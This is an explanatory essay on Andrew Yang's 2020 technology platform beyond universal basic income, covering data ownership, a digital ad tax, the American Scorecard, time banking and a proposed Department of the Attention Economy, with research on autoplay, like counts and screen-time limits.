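# Andrew Yang's 2020 technology platform beyond universal basic income

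## The campaign and human-centered capitalism

Andrew Yang is an American entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He grew up in Schenectady, New York, studied economics and political science at Brown University and law at Columbia, and left corporate law after five months to work at a series of startups. He led Manhattan Prep, a test-preparation business, until 2011, and then founded Venture for America, a nonprofit that trains recent graduates to work for startups in cities such as Detroit and Cleveland. He had never run for public office before. According to Ballotpedia's *Andrew Yang presidential campaign, 2020*, he filed as a candidate on November 6, 2017, appeared in seven of the eight Democratic debates held during his candidacy, and suspended his campaign on February 11, 2020, the day of the New Hampshire primary, where he won 2.8 percent of the vote.

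His best-known proposal was the Freedom Dividend, a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, with no means test or work requirement. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he explained that he planned to pay for it chiefly with a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT), which falls on the value that businesses add at each stage of production, and by having people on existing benefits choose between those and the dividend.

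The rest of Yang's technology platform addressed problems that a monthly check would not solve. His campaign organization, Yang 2020, released a four-part plan on November 14, 2019, with the press release *Yang Unveils Sweeping Tech Policy, Underscores Data as a Property Right* (2019). The first part would give people ownership of the personal data they generate and a share of the proceeds from it. The second would create a Department of the Attention Economy to guide the design of smartphones, social media, games and chat apps, with a focus on children. The third, aimed at disinformation, proposed a higher VAT on digital advertising, labels on ads, penalties for platforms that fail to control bots, and changes to Section 230, the US law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The fourth concerned the government's own competence. Yang wanted to revive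 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995, create a cabinet-level Department of Technology, and widen the tests that antitrust regulators apply. Yang 2020 objected to other candidates' calls to break up the largest technology companies, arguing that because nobody wants to use the fourth-best search engine, splitting Google into five smaller companies would change little.

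Yang's proposal that Americans vote on their phones drew ridicule. In *Modernize Voting* (Yang 2020), he proposed verifying the ballots with a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common) and called such voting "fraud-proof". Security experts rejected the idea because malware could alter or discard votes without anyone noticing. In *Going from bad to worse*, Park, Specter and colleagues (2021) concluded that a blockchain doesn't remove that danger and may add others. Yang had already retreated by then. Friends of Andrew Yang's *Andrew Yang Releases Comprehensive Voter Access Policy Ahead of Atlanta Debate* (2019) called for voting machines with a paper trail and no internet connection, and left mobile voting to research.

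### What Yang thought markets get wrong

Yang set out human-centered capitalism in his April 2018 book, *The War on Normal People*, before he released his November 2019 technology plan. The Yang 2020 campaign's policy page, *Human-Centered Capitalism*, reprints much of the book's argument. Human-centered capitalism has three tenets: humans are more important than money, the unit of the economy is each person rather than each dollar, and markets exist to serve common goals and values.

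Yang objected to capitalism's focus on capital efficiency. In his account, this focus served most people well as long as companies needed workers to make things and needed those workers' wages to come back as sales. He gave the example of Henry Ford, who wanted his workers to be able to buy his cars. Automation and global markets reduce both needs, so a company can grow while the town around it declines. Markets also pay little or nothing for much that people depend on, such as raising children, caring for relatives, teaching, preventive medicine, local journalism and ties between neighbors. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said the market values motherhood at zero and noted that home health aides earned about $24,000 a year in a job with 60 percent annual turnover.

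Yang illustrated the conflict between profit and welfare with an airline and a drug company. The airline refuses to honor a ticket because a last-minute customer will pay more. In the book's version, it removes passengers who have already boarded. The drug company charges an extortionate price for a life-saving medicine because its customers are desperate. Yang thought most Americans would want the airline to accept the lost revenue and the drug company to accept a moderate profit margin.

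These cases need a different remedy from that of the unpaid parent. Care within a family has no price because nobody sells it, so the remedy is income or recognition. The medicine has a price, but the buyer cannot go without it, so the remedy is a rule about prices. Yang's health plan had such rules, including price negotiation, international reference pricing and forced licensing. His proposals for human-centered capitalism itself are more general: new national measures, a different way of employing regulators, and a timebanking system. Stopping the airline from removing passengers would still require a separate rule.

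### The American Scorecard

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces. *Improve the American Scorecard* (Yang 2020) proposed a public list of 17 other measures, including health-adjusted life expectancy (which discounts years of poor health), mental health, childhood success, underemployment, infant mortality, volunteering and deaths from substance abuse. The book's list has 28, including cybersecurity, artistic vibrancy and "Design and Aesthetics". Yang thought they would all be straightforward to measure. Infant mortality is, but there is no agreed unit for national optimism or good design, and whoever picks one also decides what counts as progress.

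Yang never quite settled whether the new measures would replace GDP or supplement it. On the policy page he promised to change how the country measures its economy "from GDP and the stock market" to a broader set, while the book excerpt further down the same page recommends the new measures "in addition to GDP and job statistics". The second version is easier to defend, because a treasury needs to know how much the economy is producing to forecast tax revenue, and an index of well-being does not measure that.

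Yang's favorite authority on the point was the economist Simon Kuznets, whom he credited with introducing GDP to Congress in 1934. The report Kuznets produced for the Senate actually estimated national income, a related measure. Senator Robert La Follette had secured a resolution in 1932 directing the Commerce Department to make the estimates. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), he wanted better information for deciding how to spend federal money in the Depression. Kuznets managed the work, and the Senate received the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* in January 1934. In it, Kuznets warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", since the figure leaves out the distribution of income and the strain of earning it. In another passage, which Policy Research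 in Macroeconomics quotes, he objected to people who read a 30 percent fall in national income as a 30 percent fall in welfare.

The book quotes Kuznets's warning fairly and at length. But in a January 2020 interview with the New York Times editorial board, Yang claimed that Kuznets had said "100 years ago" that GDP was "a terrible measurement of national well-being" (Zeballos-Roig, *'We're riding a century-old measurement off a cliff'*). This overstates Kuznets's objection, which was to one inference from figures he was himself publishing.

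One difficulty with a scorecard is that the combined score depends on how its measures are weighted and scaled. Suppose a country's median income and mental health both start at an index value of 100. Over the next year, employers move many people onto better-paid night shifts, and income rises to 106 while mental health falls to 96. With equal weights, the combined score rises to 101. If income gets 30 percent of the weight and mental health 70 percent, the score falls to 99. It rises only if income gets more than 40 percent of the weight. Even with equal weights, the score would fall to 99 if the mental-health index were scaled so that the same decline showed up as eight points instead of four.

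Yang often cited record corporate profits in his speeches. *Fact-checking Andrew Yang in Muscatine, Iowa* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2020) found the claim essentially right in dollars, with profits of $1.8 trillion in the third quarter of 2019. But as a share of gross domestic income, profits were 6.6 percent, within the 4 to 8 percent range where they had been for decades.

Yang did not propose weights for the measures in his scorecard. Without weights, each party can cite whichever measure suits it, but setting them requires someone to decide, for example, how large a pay raise makes up for a given rise in anxiety. This seems the most serious objection to the idea. A decent reply is that GDP also has weights, which nobody voted for. It values things largely at market prices, so an hour of a corporate lawyer's time counts for more than many hours of a home health aide's, and an hour with one's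 own child counts for nothing. This reply does not settle which weights to use, but it weakens the claim that GDP is a neutral default.

Even if the country agreed on a scorecard, it is unclear what publishing it would change if no budget or rule depended on it. Some of the numbers were already public. Yang could tell audiences about falling life expectancy because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reported declines in 2015 and 2017, but those reports had not fixed the problem. Yang also wanted to set goals for the measures, make government departments responsible for meeting them and direct resources accordingly. But he specified no budget rule, and no consequence for a department that missed its goal. Fox, a student columnist who admired human-centered capitalism, still called it "more a bold aspiration than a policy proposal" in *Andrew Yang's Most Intriguing Idea Doesn't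 Include $1,000 a Month*.

Measures can change behavior without any law behind them, though not always as intended. Equitable Growth's *Vision 2020* (2020), a collection of policy essays, gives the example of the U.S. News college rankings. One college paid freshmen to retake the SAT admissions test to raise its average score, others hired their own graduates to improve their employment figures, and several submitted false data. The same essay argues that GDP's central place in debate affects which policies pass, and notes that supporters of the 2017 tax cuts promoted them as a way to increase growth. So Yang was probably right that the choice of headline number matters. However, departments with scorecard targets would also be tempted to manipulate their results, and some of his measures are much easier to inflate than others. An agency could report more volunteers by loosening the definition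 of volunteering, but it would have a harder time manipulating infant mortality figures.

Official work on alternatives has continued, mostly to supplement GDP. Congressional Democrats reintroduced a bill in December 2019 to broaden the government's growth statistics. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, United Nations member states called for measures of progress that complement or go beyond GDP, and Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an expert group on such measures in May 2025. GDP remains prominent in American politics. In February 2026, ABC News (2026) compared President Trump's claim of a "roaring" economy with 2025 GDP growth of 2.2 percent and described GDP as "widely considered the top measure of economic health".

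### Regulators and time credits

Yang proposed paying regulators salaries competitive with senior private-sector jobs and then banning them from ever working in private industry. The ban removes an official's incentive to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, and the pay is meant to attract good people despite the ban. The pay may not be enough, because it makes up only for the years a person spends in government, while the ban rules out industry work for the rest of that person's career. A 40-year-old engineer would therefore give up far more than a 62-year-old executive. The likely recruits are people near retirement and people who mean to stay in public service for good. Neither group is an obvious source of current technical knowledge, which Yang was eager to bring into government under his November 2019 technology plan. A ban of a few years, or one limited to companies the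 official had regulated, would lose less talent but provide less protection.

Yang proposed time banking to reward work that markets ignore. Ordinary time banks treat every member's hour as equal. *Enhance Generalized Exchange Economy Using Blockchain* gives the example of someone who earns one credit for an hour's massage and can spend it on an hour of another member's help. Yang 2020's *Modern Time Banking* describes a looser scheme. The federal government would launch an app and seed it with points, and local administrators would then take over. People would earn points by volunteering at a shelter, coaching little league, tutoring a student or fixing a neighbor's appliance. They could give the points to a neighbor who waters their plants, or trade them for tickets to a ball game or a meeting with a local official. Yang also offered a visit to the White House as a prize.

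The first version was more ambitious and involved a new currency, the Digital Social Credit, which people could convert into dollars. In an interview with Clarke in *A New Kind of Economy*, Yang gave the example of a government effort to improve school results in Mississippi. A tutor would document the hours, a local nonprofit would confirm them, and the tutor could exchange the credits for cash or for discounts at certain vendors. The Blaze (2018) compared the idea to China's social credit system, which can restrict the travel of people with poor scores. Yang's credits carried no penalties, which are what alarms people most about the Chinese system. By March 2019 the campaign was using the name Modern Time Banking, and its later page on the scheme doesn't mention conversion into dollars.

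Dropping the cash rewards made the scheme cheaper and gave people less reason to report false hours. It also made the scheme a weaker answer to the problem Yang had diagnosed, because someone who has left a job to look after a parent can't pay rent with a ticket to a ball game. The Freedom Dividend would have had to cover that rent.

Time banks have a long but modest record. The first opened in Japan in 1973, and Doughnut Economics Action Lab counts more than 40 countries that have had them, mostly through nonprofits and social enterprises. Around 2001 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, hired the journalist Susan Dentzler to judge their prospects in long-term care. She concluded that they were a noble way of serving a few people and "nothing to be relied upon to meet the needs of the masses", a verdict reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Time Banking* (2011).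 She compared them to windmills and solar panels, but time banks have not grown as solar power has.

Zhang (2021) wrote for a Chinese government research center about schemes in which younger volunteers earn care for their own old age. The paper found unclear standards for measuring and exchanging credits, weak quality checks, and difficulty getting people to trust a reward that may be decades away. Federal backing would help with trust, but measurement would be harder under Yang's plan than in an ordinary time bank, which uses the hour as its unit. Yang wanted each community to choose the activities it rewards. Without a common rate, a point could stand for an afternoon at a shelter in one town and a few minutes at the town fair in the next.

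## Data as a property right

Yang thought about personal data much as he thought about unpaid care: people produce something valuable, and the market pays them nothing for it. The Yang campaign's *Data as a Property Right* promised a law that would make individuals the owners of the data they generate when they use phones, computers and websites. As owners they would have seven rights:

- to know what data a company will collect and how it will use it
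- to opt out of collection or sharing
- to learn whether a website has data on them, and what that data is
- to have all data about them deleted on request
- to know when ownership of their data changes hands
- to hear promptly about any breach that includes their information
- to download their data in a standard format and take it to another platform

Yang's proposal would also require companies to get each user's active consent before collecting any data. People could waive their rights and share their data, but then they should "receive a share of the economic value" it generates.

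The page therefore lists both a right to opt out and an opt-in requirement, which set opposite defaults. An opt-out rule lets a company collect data about everyone who never finds the settings page, while an opt-in rule forbids this. If both apply, the sensible reading is that a company needs a user's consent to begin collecting and that the user can withdraw it later. This is much stricter than the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which lets people tell a business to stop selling their data. Black (2021) pointed out in *Who Owns Your Data?* that California's opt-out works only against businesses that sell data. The default also affects payment, because a company that needs consent has a reason to pay for it, while one that may collect until told to stop need only pay the few who object.

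Yang was promoting the idea by mid-August 2019, when MediaPost's *Presidential Hopeful Andrew Yang Touting Data As A Property Right* (2019) covered it. On August 16, a reader commented on the article that Yang's policy statement "doesn't actually say that we would own our data". On October 1, RetailWire's *Presidential candidate argues digital data is personal property* (2019) described a "new policy paper" that did say people would own their data, which suggests that the campaign had strengthened the wording. The November 2019 technology plan repeated the policy page almost word for word, but added a tax and a requirement that every platform offer a way to use its service without giving up personal data. The plan did not specify whether platforms could charge for that version.

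The seven rights don't depend on ownership. Chen, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, compared them with the CCPA and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Neither law makes data property, but together they already covered much of Yang's list. Chen concluded that the only part without precedent was individuals selling data to companies. Selling data does require something like ownership, because the seller needs a claim that the buyer must pay to obtain. But the government could tax advertising and send everyone a check regardless of who owned the data, and a tax was the only payment mechanism in Yang's November plan.

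### The tax on digital ads

Yang's 2020 campaign promised a value-added tax (VAT) on digital ads and data use, so that everyone whose data helps to sell ads "will get a slice of every digital ad". In its discussion of disinformation, the plan also presented the tax as a way to push companies toward ad-free subscriptions. Neither the plan nor the policy page named a rate for the tax. For luxury goods, Yang suggested a rate slightly above his general VAT rate of 10 percent, according to PJ Media's *2020 Candidate Andrew Yang Says U.S. Needs a Value Added Tax* (2019).

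A rough calculation shows how large each adult's share might have been. The November plan cited a projection that the American personal-data industry would be worth $197.7 billion by 2022. That figure covers more than advertising, but Yang wanted to tax data use as well, so it can stand in for the tax base. Cooney (2019), in *How would Andrew Yang give Americans $1,000 per month?*, reported an estimate that the Freedom Dividend would cost $2.8 trillion a year, which implies about 233 million adults at $12,000 each. A 10 percent tax would then raise about $20 billion, or $85 per adult per year, and a 20 percent tax would yield $169 per adult. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50 percent tax on large companies' digital ad revenue, as Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* describes. Applied to this whole base, their rate would produce $424 per adult per year, or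 $35 a month, if companies did not change their behavior.

A VAT is also an odd way to raise money from ads or discourage advertisers. Each business charges VAT on its sales and gets back the VAT it paid to its suppliers. In Cooney's example, a department store pays $1 of VAT when it buys a T-shirt, charges its customer $2 of VAT, and gets the $1 back. A store that paid $20 of VAT on $100 of ads would likewise claim back the $20, so a higher rate on ads would raise almost no extra money and discourage few advertisers. To achieve either of Yang's aims, the law would have to deny the refund, which would turn the VAT into an ordinary tax on ad sales.

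Even then, the two aims would conflict. If the tax led platforms to replace half of their advertising with subscriptions, the $169 annual payment, roughly enough for one streaming service, would fall by half just as users began paying for those subscriptions.

A modest tax probably would not change how platforms make money. The economist Paul Romer, who also proposed a digital ad tax in 2019 to encourage subscriptions, later suggested rates that rise above 70 percent on a company's ad revenue beyond $60 billion a year. Maryland's tax, which took effect in 2022, runs from 2.5 to 10 percent. According to Brookings, it raised about $93 million in its first year and $82.5 million in its second, and the state earmarked the money for education. Brookings also warned that platforms may simply raise their ad prices, shifting the cost to advertisers such as local restaurants. Maryland had banned companies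 from passing the tax on to customers through added fees, but an appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the ban violated the First Amendment.

### The economics of ownership

The best economic case for Yang's idea rests on the benefits of sharing data and has little to do with fairness. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) starts from the fact that any number of firms can use the same data at once without using it up. Economists call such goods nonrival. A barrel of oil is rival, because only one buyer can burn it. If data improves products and costs nothing to reuse, society loses when one firm keeps it to itself.

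Firms have a motive to hoard data. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti gave the example of Tesla, which collects driving data from its customers' cars. Selling the data to Waymo would help a competitor, so Tesla has reason to keep it to itself. If the drivers owned the data, they could sell it to both companies, and both would build safer cars.

Their model makes a firm's output equal to its labor multiplied by its data raised to a small power, which they set at 0.06. With labor fixed, doubling a firm's data therefore raises its output directly by about 4 percent. The data comes partly from the firm's own customers and partly from other firms. A firm that owns its data uses all of it, because it ignores its customers' privacy, but sells little of it, because sales make it likelier that a rival will replace it. Consumers who own their data weigh the loss of privacy against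 the price and don't care which firm survives. The 2019 working paper by Jones and Tonetti gives these results for the baseline case:

| Who decides | Share of data sold or shared with other firms | Welfare relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody, because the law bans sales | 0% | 39.6% |

The last column measures welfare in terms of consumption, and by that measure firm ownership is as bad as the optimal economy with 7.5 percent less to consume. Jones and Tonetti presented the numbers as an illustration and cautioned against comparing them with facts about the American economy. Their model treats data as equally useful to every firm and leaves out some of the ways data can hurt people, such as when an insurer uses it to turn away the sick.

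The model supports data ownership more than a dividend. In the model, firms know that their customers can resell their data, so they charge higher prices to capture that income. Tesla drivers would earn money from their data and pay more for their cars. The gain comes from wider use of the data, and a tax on ads would not increase that use.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) reached a gloomier conclusion because they considered what one person's data reveals about someone else. In their simplest example, a platform has two users, each of whom owns their own data. Information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values privacy at only 0.5 and is willing to sell. But the two users are so alike that the first user's data also reveals almost everything about the second. The second user then has little left to protect and will sell for next to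 nothing. Because the second user's data also reveals almost everything about the first, the first user's price drops to about zero too.

Suppose the second user values privacy at 3. The platform gains 2 from knowing both users, and the users lose a total of 3.5, so the trade causes a net loss of 1.5. Almost none of the platform's gain reaches the users, even though they owned the data from the start. A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't value privacy. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey as a sign that small rewards overcome privacy concerns. Most of the MIT students who took part would share the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza, but much of the privacy at stake belonged to the friends.

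Competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues found that it can make matters worse. A uniform tax on data sales might help or hurt, because it also blocks sales that benefit everyone. Taxes tailored to each person would work in theory but would require an impossible amount of information. Acemoglu and colleagues proposed a trusted intermediary that would collect everyone's data and, before passing any on, remove whatever it reveals about people who had refused to share. They acknowledged that finding one people could trust would be difficult.

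The two models suit different kinds of data. Jones and Tonetti were thinking of medical scans and driving records, which improve a product for everyone. The second model seems more accurate for advertising, Yang's main complaint, where a platform profits from predicting what a particular person will do. Ownership might be a decent way to get scans to more researchers, but it looks like a poor way to get people paid for the ads they see.

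### Objections from law and industry

Cofone, in *Beyond Data Ownership*, argued that proposals such as Yang's are really about consent. They would forbid companies to take data without the person's agreement, and they rely on that agreement to produce a fair price. But individuals have little bargaining power against a large company, and they can't foresee what it will infer by combining many harmless-looking facts. Cofone added that selling data creates a moral hazard. Once a company has paid for data, it has little reason to protect it or limit its use, because the seller has no further claim. Cofone proposed keeping the consent rules, holding companies to the purpose for which they collected the data, and letting people sue over privacy harms even when a company had followed the rules.

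Yang's page is especially open to this criticism because it lets people "waive these rights" in return for a share of the value. Taken literally, this wording means that someone who took the money would lose the right to be told about a breach. Under a better law, the company would pay only to use the data, and the person would keep the rights to deletion and breach notices whatever they had signed.

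One person's data is also hard to separate from another's. Black contrasted data with a plot of land, which has a clear boundary with the neighbor's plot. A purchase record describes the shop as well as the customer, and a message has a sender and a recipient. If either party can sell such data alone, the other loses control of it, but if both must agree, many useful sales will never happen.

Techdirt's *Andrew Yang's Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Tech Policy* warned that property in data would be a new kind of intellectual property and would attract "privacy trolls", like the firms that buy patents in order to sue. That danger depends on whether people can sell their legal claims outright. A law could forbid such sales and still let people appoint an agent to bargain for them. Techdirt also argued that users already receive their share of the value through free services. These services do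 compensate users to some extent, but Acemoglu and colleagues counted them as part of the price of data and still found the price too low.

NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, predicted "more paywalls and less content" and said that Americans prefer ad-funded services to paid ones by three to one. That preference is plausible, but it doesn't show what people would choose if the ad-funded service also had to ask their permission and pay them. The prediction about paywalls is a stronger objection, since subscriptions were one of the plan's aims, and a flat monthly fee takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's.

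### After the campaign

Yang launched the Data Dividend Project in June 2020. It aimed to mobilize one million people within a year, according to Wyrich in *Andrew Yang wants people to get paid for data*. The CCPA, which had taken effect that January, allowed Californians to name an "authorized agent" to exercise their rights. Members would name the project as their agent, and it would bargain with technology companies for all of them at once. In *Make tech companies pay you for your data*, Yang wrote that companies would have to uphold users' rights, compensate them or risk losing the use of their data.

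The first of those options was the weak point. The CCPA gave people no right to payment, so a company could honor every request and owe nothing. The project also had little leverage. A million people would be 0.04 percent of Facebook's almost 2.5 billion monthly users, and a platform can infer a good deal about those who leave from those who stay. There is no sign that the project reached its target or won payments from a large platform. In November 2020, it filed a court brief supporting Chrome users who accused Google of taking their data despite a promise not to. BFA (2020), one of the law firms that brought the suit, reported that the brief backed the argument that personal data has economic value.

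Yang had more success with privacy rights. In 2020 he became chair of the advisory board of Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind the CCPA, and campaigned for Proposition 24. International Business Times' *Former Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang To Support California Data Privacy Proposal* described the measure as rewriting parts of the CCPA. Voters approved it that November. It gave Californians more control over their data and created a state agency to enforce the law, but it did not make data a form of property or require anyone to pay for it. When Yang founded the Forward Party in 2021, its six founding principles included human-centered capitalism and a universal basic income, but not data ownership.

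American law has since moved mainly toward privacy rights, with California in the lead. In January 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened a free platform where residents can, in a few minutes, ask more than 580 data brokers to delete their information. Data brokers gather and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. The agency's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported that more than 300,000 people had signed up in the first five months. The platform makes it practical for large numbers of people to use one of Yang's seven rights without an agent like the Data Dividend Project, but it doesn't pay them.

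Ownership has made much less progress. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced the Own Your Own Data Act in 2019, which would have given people property rights in their data, but it did not become law. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. This bill relies on lawsuits and creates no dividend, so it is closer to Cofone's remedy than to Yang's, although Techdirt had mocked Yang's platform in 2019 as an exaggerated version of Hawley's ideas.

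Training is also the use for which Jones and Tonetti's argument is strongest, since an algorithm that reads medical scans improves with every hospital's data. Tonetti warned in an interview with the American Economic Association that a law that protects privacy by stopping firms from selling or sharing data does so "in a really costly way". A consent rule would avoid much of that cost only if developers could cheaply ask millions of people for permission and people had some reason to agree.

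## The Department of the Attention Economy

Paying people for their data would still leave platforms with a reason to keep them scrolling. In an attention economy, companies compete for people's time and sell it to advertisers. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon) traces the practice to Paris in 1836, when two daily newspapers sold advertising and charged half as much as their competitors. Platforms can measure attention far more precisely than a newspaper could and adjust their products to capture more of it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets over 95 percent of its revenue from advertising.

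Yang concluded that self-regulation would fail because a company that made its app less absorbing would lose money. In The New York Times' *We Talked to Andrew Yang. Here's How He'd Fix the Internet*, he imagined the department reviewing 20 of a company's design choices and requiring it to change 10. Asked why he wouldn't strengthen the Federal Trade Commission instead, he laughed and replied that five more regulators there would not know what to do. He wanted to base the department in Silicon Valley because he doubted that his design ethicists would move to Washington.

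The design ethicist Yang had in mind was Tristan Harris, a friend who had held that title at Google. Fortune (2018) described the job as considering how to steer human minds ethically. The campaign called apps "dopamine slot machines", and Yang credited Harris with the slot-machine comparison in a later essay, *Our Kids Are Walking Around with Slot Machines in Their Pockets*. The campaign's documents do not credit Harris with any particular rule. In testimony to Congress in January 2020, Harris (2020) argued that YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat were becoming infrastructure for children's development. This resembles Yang's earlier suggestion that the government might regulate platforms as utilities.

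### Why not break the companies up?

Yang's main rival on technology policy, Senator Elizabeth Warren, wanted to break up the largest companies. In Good Morning America's *Andrew Yang says big tech companies would be 'well served'*, published before the first debates in June 2019, Yang also called many of them too big and suggested they split themselves up. But he didn't think breaking them up would help young people's mental health. In a CNN article, *As president, I will establish a Department of the Attention Economy*, he argued that "four Facebooks competing for our attention might make the problem worse."

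The logic is sound but incomplete. A network without rivals will eventually lose some users if it wears them out, but if one of four competing networks does less to hold users' attention, it will immediately lose their time to the other three. Competition could still help people who want a calmer network if they could switch without losing touch with their friends. Yang's proposed right to take data to another platform would make that a little easier.

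The argument also applies only to attention, not to Amazon's power over the merchants who sell through its site. On that problem, Yang 2020 wanted Amazon to treat competing sellers equally or stop selling its own goods. It also accepted that regulators should sometimes make a technology company sell off parts of its business. Yang's position was therefore closer to Warren's than his jokes about the fourth-best search engine implied.

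### The department's tasks

Under Yang's *Minimize Harm of Modern Tech on Our Children* (2020), the department would write design guidelines, some general and some for particular ages. It would also investigate whether the government should regulate some companies the way it had regulated phone companies, broadcasters and newspapers, on the grounds that these companies now function as "public utilities and news sources".

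Yang never chose between these two comparisons, which lead to opposite rules. A phone company has to carry everyone's calls and isn't responsible for what callers say, so a platform regulated as a utility could not remove a conspiracy theorist. A newspaper chooses what to print and is legally responsible for it, so a platform regulated as a newspaper might have to do so.

The campaign also promised standards to protect children from "extreme or inappropriate content" and incentives to produce good programs for them. Companies would give parents guidance similar to film ratings, and schools would teach children to use technology responsibly. Yang wanted game publishers to disclose the odds on loot boxes, which are bundles of virtual items that players buy without knowing the contents. He also wanted publishers to get an adult's approval for every purchase in free games marketed to minors.

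The content standards face the most serious free-speech problem. Federal regulators can restrict what broadcasters air partly because broadcasters use scarce public airwaves, and the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to the internet in 1997. In 2011 it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Gillespie (2019) predicted in *Andrew Yang's 'Department of the Attention Economy'* that the department would "inevitably limit speech and expression". This seems right about a ban on violent imagery, but it is less convincing about a ban on autoplay, which would apply regardless of what a video shows.

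### The design rules

The policy page lists features that the department would discourage or, if needed, regulate:

- autoplay video for children under 16
- the queues that allow infinite scrolling
- unlimited recommendations, which it would cap at a daily number
- notification signs and "like" counts, which it would reduce
- unlimited hours, which it would cap for children after machine learning had detected that a child was using the device

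Yang went further in his CNN article, where he called for removing autoplay, capping recommendations for "each user each day", and hiding follower counts as well as likes. He mentioned no age for the autoplay rule. Removing autoplay for everyone would restrict adults who may like it, but removing it only for children would require the platform to know which users are children.

Software that identifies children by their behavior reduces everyone's privacy because it has to examine every user, and it will make mistakes. Suppose a tenth of a platform's users are under 16, and the software recognizes 90 percent of them but also mistakes 5 percent of older users for children. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 90 children and 45 older people, and miss 10 children. The 45 older people, a third of everyone flagged, would then have to accept a child's limits or prove their age, perhaps by uploading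 an identity document. Yang also wanted every service to offer a version without data collection, in which a platform could not study behavior at all.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced a bill against many of the same features in July 2019. His Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act would have banned infinite scroll, autoplay and rewards for continued use, for adults as well as children. It would also have limited use of each platform to 30 minutes a day, though users could raise or remove the limit. Yang's hours cap was narrower because it covered only children, but he mentioned no way to opt out of it. Hawley's bill, which died without a vote, relied on the FTC for enforcement, whereas Yang wanted a new department.

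Techdirt accused both men of wanting to be the internet's product manager and asked why officials would be good at it. Yang replied that he would hire people like Harris. But even experts have to guess how users will respond to a change. Researchers have since tested several of the changes Yang wanted.

### Testing the rules

The best evidence concerns autoplay. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 American adults for 10 to 17 days. Half of them turned autoplay off, which stopped the next episode from starting automatically after five seconds. The study compared each group's viewing with its previous six months, using records that participants had obtained from Netflix through the kind of data-access right Yang supported. Participants had been watching about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Turning autoplay off significantly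 reduced both figures. The experiment did not include children, and the change may do less on TikTok, where people swipe from one short video to the next.

For such apps, infinite scroll is the more important feature. Researchers have mostly studied ways to interrupt it. In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), 72 people spent a week with an app that showed a reminder, which they could dismiss, after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. People who were at home and in a bad mood took longer to stop, which suggests that reminders work least well when people may need them most. *Can't Stop* (2026) tested a subtler approach with 104 people, using visual effects and vibration that made scrolling gradually more annoying and reached full strength after three and a half minutes. Yang proposed removing the endless feed, which neither experiment did, so they don't show how much time that would save.

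A cap on recommendations would affect platforms very differently. On an app where every video is a recommendation and lasts 30 seconds, a cap of 100 a day would end the session after 50 minutes. On a site where videos last ten minutes, the same cap would allow almost 17 hours of viewing. The department would have had to set a separate cap for each service and revise it whenever the service changed.

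Yang was most confident about hiding likes. Instagram had begun hiding like counts from some users in 2019, and he wrote in his CNN article that it should extend the change "as soon as possible". According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Screenagers, Facebook employees told Mark Zuckerberg in 2020 that the test had not changed "overall well-being measures". Instagram said that some people had found the change helpful and others annoying, according to Techdirt's *Instagram's Big Experiment With De-Prioritizing 'Likes' Fizzles*. Grosser, in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, argued that a company whose profits depend on growth would never make a serious change.

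That is a good reason to distrust Instagram's own tests, but an independent experiment also found little benefit. For *The Uneven Benefits of Hiding Social Cues*, researchers built an Instagram-like app and randomly assigned 140 young adults to use it with or without visible metrics for three weeks. Hiding the metrics had no significant effect on mood or on flourishing, a broader measure of well-being. People without metrics felt slightly more supported by others, by 0.14 points, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different follower counts. People without metrics also looked at fewer photos, averaging 49 compared with 88. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

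The researchers also concluded that hiding metrics on Instagram improved the mood of more neurotic users. Their estimates seem to show the opposite. Given how they coded the two groups, hiding metrics raised positive mood by 0.31 points among people well below average in neuroticism and lowered it by 0.18 among those well above. If the estimates are right, a ban on like counts could make anxious users feel worse.

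Turning off notifications has also done less than its advocates hoped. BGR's *Here's How Distracting Your Phone Notifications Really Are (According To Science)* describes a randomized trial of just over 200 Android users aged 18 to 30, half of whom disabled notifications for a week. That half used their phones as much and checked them as often as the others. Notifications might still harm concentration. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reported that each one disrupts it for about seven seconds, so 100 notifications a day would disrupt it for nearly 12 minutes. This would be a reason to limit notifications during school hours, even if doing so doesn't reduce screen time.

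Limits on total time have had larger effects. In a trial published in 2025, researchers asked healthy students to keep their phone use under two hours a day for three weeks. Among the 111 students analyzed, those with the limit reported less depression and stress and better sleep than a control group, with small to medium effects. After the trial ended, their screen time rose again and their gains faded. The students knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Earlier trials had mixed results. In one, a limit of ten minutes per platform per day reduced depression, while another reduced screen time but not depression.

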